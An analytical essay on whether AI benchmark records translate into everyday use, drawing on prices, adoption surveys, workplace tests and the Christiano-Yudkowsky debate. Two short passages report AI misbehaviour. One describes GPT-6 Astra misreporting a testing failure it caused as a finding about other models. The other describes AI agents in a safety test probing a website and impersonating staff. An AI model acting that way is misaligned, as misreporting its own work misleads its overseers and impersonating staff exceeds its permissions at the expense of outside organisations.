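Under the formula behind the Epoch index, the same gain in points can greatly raise the success rate on a hard task and barely change it on an easy one. On an easy task, with a difficulty of 120 and a slope of 0.15, a model at 169 points would succeed 99.94 percent of the time and a model at 174 points 99.97 percent, a difference nobody would notice. On a task with a difficulty of 170 and the same slope, those five points would raise the success rate from 46 to 65 percent.

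Many everyday requests are probably closer to the easy task. Practical advice made up 28.1 percent of ChatGPT requests and coding help only 4.6 percent, according to *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026). But advice can be difficult too, and a user may not notice when it is wrong.

Price also limits how widely people use the best model. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens (pieces of text) that it reads and $40 per million that it writes. A request with 10,000 tokens of background and a 2,000-token answer costs 16 cents. One such answer a day for 700 million people would cost $112 million a day. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) concludes that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks.

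The supply of chips also limits how widely a new model can be used, because every copy needs hardware to run on. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in the world's capacity to run AI agents at 4.6-fold in a year. If a new model needs five times as much computing per request as the old one, it takes about a year of that growth to serve the same number of requests. The wait could be shorter if software becomes more efficient, or longer if demand grows.

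Even so, people's use of AI has grown quickly. A poll by Epoch AI and Ipsos found that 8 percent of US adults used AI at least six days a week in March 2026 and 19 percent did in August, as Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months*. At that pace the share doubles every four months. Two readings are too few to establish a discontinuity, but they are good evidence that typical practice can change much faster with AI than it did when airlines switched to jets.

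OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks over time. Both trends could continue for a while even if the models stopped improving, so more frequent use doesn't necessarily mean that people are using better models.

### The cost of a fixed score

If price keeps most people from using a new ability, how fast the price falls matters as much as the record. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

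In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for four hundredths of a cent a question, a 725-fold fall in cost.

The price falls fastest when a score is new, at about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. The 725-fold fall came about a year sooner than it would have at the average rate of 13-fold a year, but it almost exactly matched the faster rate for new scores.

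The price of a given score was already falling so fast that a ten-year discontinuity is practically impossible, since the price would have to fall about 140 billion-fold at once.

Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one finding that the price of a given level of performance falls 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level, and another that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another. All these estimates show prices falling, but a single figure such as 13-fold depends on which tests the researchers choose.

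The lowest price at which any AI model reaches a given benchmark score is also a record. One cheap new model can lower it as soon as it is released, even if nobody switches. The average price customers pay depends on which models they choose. A company that always spends its $1,000 a month on the newest model gets better answers every year, but its bill doesn't fall.

Nils Lehr, who commented on the article, asked how much of the fall in price came from investors covering AI companies' losses. These subsidies could matter, but they would have to grow very quickly to explain the trend. If sellers covered all their costs three years ago and now cover only half, the subsidy would explain a 2-fold fall, whereas a price that falls 13-fold a year falls about 2,200-fold in three years.

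Another commenter, Mira, pointed out that a finished piece of work costs more than the AI's answer, because someone has to check it and failed attempts have to be repeated. If each attempt costs $a$ in AI use and $h$ in a reviewer's time, and the reviewer accepts a share $p$ of attempts, the average cost of an accepted result is

$$\frac{a + h}{p}$$

Suppose the AI costs $3 per attempt, reviewing each attempt costs $20, and the reviewer accepts half of them. Each accepted result then costs $46. If a year of falling prices makes the AI 13 times cheaper, that cost falls only to about $40. If the AI's price stays the same but it becomes reliable enough that the reviewer accepts 90 percent of attempts, the cost falls to about $26.

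### How soon open-weight models catch up

An *open-weight* model is one that anyone can download and run. In October 2026, the best one on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Mantell and Stewart therefore estimate that open-weight models lag by six to seven months, though they warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

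Models small enough to run on a home computer take longer to reach the same performance. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the leading models. The estimate is based on several general tests, and the gap may have changed since.

Benchmark scores may also understate the lag between the leading closed models and open-weight ones. When Epoch AI gave six models realistic tasks from its own work, the open-weight models struggled even on the well-defined tasks, which the leading closed models handled best.

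Slow fleet turnover spreads a sudden improvement over time, but a lag only delays it. If the best open-weight model matched each record seven months late, a jump in the record would reappear at full size. By then, the cheapest way to reach that score might cost about a twelfth as much, if the price fell at the rate Roodman and Bye found for new scores.

A jump in the record can be useful advance notice, even when it doesn't immediately affect most users. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw the weights. The lag may not stay at six or seven months, because it depends on developers continuing to publish strong models.

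### Results at work

Prices and scores are of limited use to an employer judging whether an AI can do a job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested six models on 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the background a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

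The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues write that they would have rejected or sent back every one of these tasks if a person had submitted it, so the average doesn't show how much of the work the models could do. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22 percent of runs produced no answer, then reported the failures as an important finding about those models.

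In November Epoch AI tested the two models that had just reached the top of its index. Although the record had risen by five points, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that these two models and four others still fell short of the standard for employees.

This is a small test at one organisation, and its design makes AI look somewhat less useful than it is. The researchers removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

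The change was much larger on a broader test, the Remote Labor Index. It uses real freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the result. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best AI agent completed 2.5 percent of projects acceptably when the index began. Fable 5 later completed 15.8 percent, about double Opus 4.8's 8.3 percent. Some of the gain came from better software around the models.

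These percentages are still records, though on more realistic work, because they describe the best agent tested. They don't measure how many clients have replaced a freelancer with an AI. A client would also need to trust the AI with files, accounts and customers, which carries risk. Epoch AI encountered this risk in October, when AI agents in another company's safety test probed its website and impersonated staff, though they reached no private data.

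### Developers, firms and national statistics

Most people use AI as an assistant, so its effect on their speed is closer to typical practice. In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced software developers working on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. They took 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. Those tools were far weaker than today's, so the result is now more useful as a warning about self-reported gains than as an estimate of AI's effect.

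METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a newer pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to make a model-training program run faster. Each participant was randomly assigned either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

That is good evidence that a better model can help ordinary users soon after its release, at least on a task with a clear measure of success. It compares two AI models, so it can't show how much either one helps compared with no AI. A whole job also speeds up by less than one task in it. If AI makes a fraction $f$ of the work $k$ times faster, the overall speed-up is

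$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

With $k = 1.8$ and half of the work affected, the job as a whole becomes about 1.3 times faster.

Firms have been slower than individuals to take up AI. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, about 4 percent of businesses used it in autumn 2023 and about 9 percent in mid-2025. Those figures are now old, and the survey counts a firm with one user the same as a firm that has reorganised around AI.

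Productivity statistics are even harder to move. If a fifth of all workers saved 5 percent of their hours, the country would produce the same output in 1 percent fewer hours, and output per hour would rise by about 1 percent. US productivity growth can change by more than that from one year to the next for other reasons. A real gain from AI could therefore go unnoticed for some time, and a good year for productivity wouldn't prove that AI caused it.

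Hong and colleagues think their results may help explain why AI's economic effects have grown more slowly than benchmark scores. If an output meets 65 percent of the requirements, a person still has to find and fix the mistakes. Once the AI meets all of them, the employer can hand the task over to it.

### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the forerunners

Whether those handovers will come gradually or suddenly is part of an older dispute. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects the metrics people care about to change fairly smoothly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects a much more abrupt change. They debated the question at length in 2021.

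Christiano argues that if a metric is valuable, many people compete to improve it and use each improvement as soon as it is worthwhile. A new method that eventually overtakes the old one usually starts out worse but improves faster. Suppose the old method scores 100 and gains 2 points a year, while the new one scores 40 and gains 10. The new method takes the lead after seven and a half years, when both score 115. The best available score then rises five times as fast as before, but it doesn't jump when the lead changes.

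Christiano allows for exceptions, such as a project so expensive that nobody can build a small version first. As a rough guess, big jumps account for about 10 percent of progress on problems people care about, on a logarithmic scale. If performance improved 1,000-fold, big jumps would contribute a factor of 2 and smaller steps a factor of 500.

Yudkowsky and others reply that weak forerunners may change very little until one suddenly matters. Crude cars existed for years before they threatened the horse trade, and an investor in horses who waited for cars to affect the business would have had little time to react. A new method also attracts little money while it is still worse than the old one, so it can improve rapidly once investors notice it. If a few inventions have far larger effects than the rest, rare jumps can matter a great deal even if Christiano's 10 percent figure is right.

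The car fits both accounts, depending on the metric. Americans had about 8,000 registered cars in 1900, nearly half a million in 1910 and about 8 million in 1920. This growth was very fast, about 50 percent a year in the first decade and 33 percent in the second, but it was spread over twenty years. The number of horses and mules on American farms kept rising until the late 1910s and then fell for decades, so counting horses gave almost no warning of a change that was visible well in advance in car registrations.

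Work with many steps can produce a similar delay. If an AI gets each step right with probability $q$ and all $n$ steps of a job have to be right, the AI completes the job with probability $q^n$.

| Steps in the job | $q = 0.90$ | $q = 0.95$ | $q = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.6% | 37% |
| Average of the three | 24% | 38% | 71% |

The AI seems useless for the 100-step job until it is very reliable, and then it quickly gets better at the job. This supports Yudkowsky's point about forerunners. But the average across jobs rises more evenly, because short jobs become possible well before long ones. That supports Christiano if the economy contains many jobs of different lengths. The calculation also assumes that the AI can't find and correct its own mistakes. If it could, long jobs would become possible sooner.

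So far, the evidence on general measures of AI fits Christiano's account better than Yudkowsky's. The Epoch index has risen mostly in small steps, with a few larger ones, and the price of reaching a given score has fallen quickly but steadily. The number of solved mathematics problems fits Yudkowsky's account better, since it jumped decades ahead of trend after many years in which AI contributed little.

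Neither kind of evidence settles what would happen if AI became able to do most AI research. That would change the speed of improvement itself, and past trends in prices and scores contain no example of it.

### When one system is enough

Wide use hardly matters when one success changes the situation for everyone. In 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI created two different files with the same digital fingerprint under SHA-1, a method that software had long used to check whether files were genuine. The work took an enormous amount of computing and few others could have repeated it, but one example was enough to prove SHA-1 unsafe for that purpose.

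If an AI found a weakness in a widely used cipher, it wouldn't matter that the model was too expensive for ordinary customers or failed on most other problems. Anyone who wants to know whether a cipher is safe needs to know what the best AI systems can do, including unreleased ones.

Defence against attacks on a weak cipher depends on how many people replace the cipher. If owners fix 10 percent of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, about half are still vulnerable after six or seven months and 28 percent after a year. Because the attack depends on a record result and typical practice takes time to catch up, a sudden advance can favour attackers for a while, even if defenders have the same AI.

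A new ability doesn't always lead to harm. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) links to an Epoch AI finding that the number of cyber incidents stayed flat after the release of Fable 5. Safeguards or better defences might explain this, and some attacks take a long time to come to light.

AI research inside a single company is another case where the record matters more than wide use. The company can give its best model to its own researchers months before customers see it. METR (2026) recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, almost seven weeks before Anthropic announced the model. METR judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

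Even inside one company, a better model doesn't speed up everything equally. Researchers spend part of their time waiting for experiments to finish and deciding which ones to run, and in Epoch AI's tests, models were still weak at designing informative experiments. If a model made half of the work ten times faster and left the rest unchanged, research overall would go only about 1.8 times as fast. That overall speedup would grow as AI took over more of the remaining half.

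A company can also run many copies of a model without any outside customers. Stewart cites an upper estimate from Epoch AI that the world could soon have nearly 2 billion AI agents, if they run on models that need little computing. The most capable models need more computing per copy, so far fewer could run at once, but a research company might need only thousands.

Outsiders have trouble following this kind of progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, Anthropic said it made redactions to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about what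 it meant.
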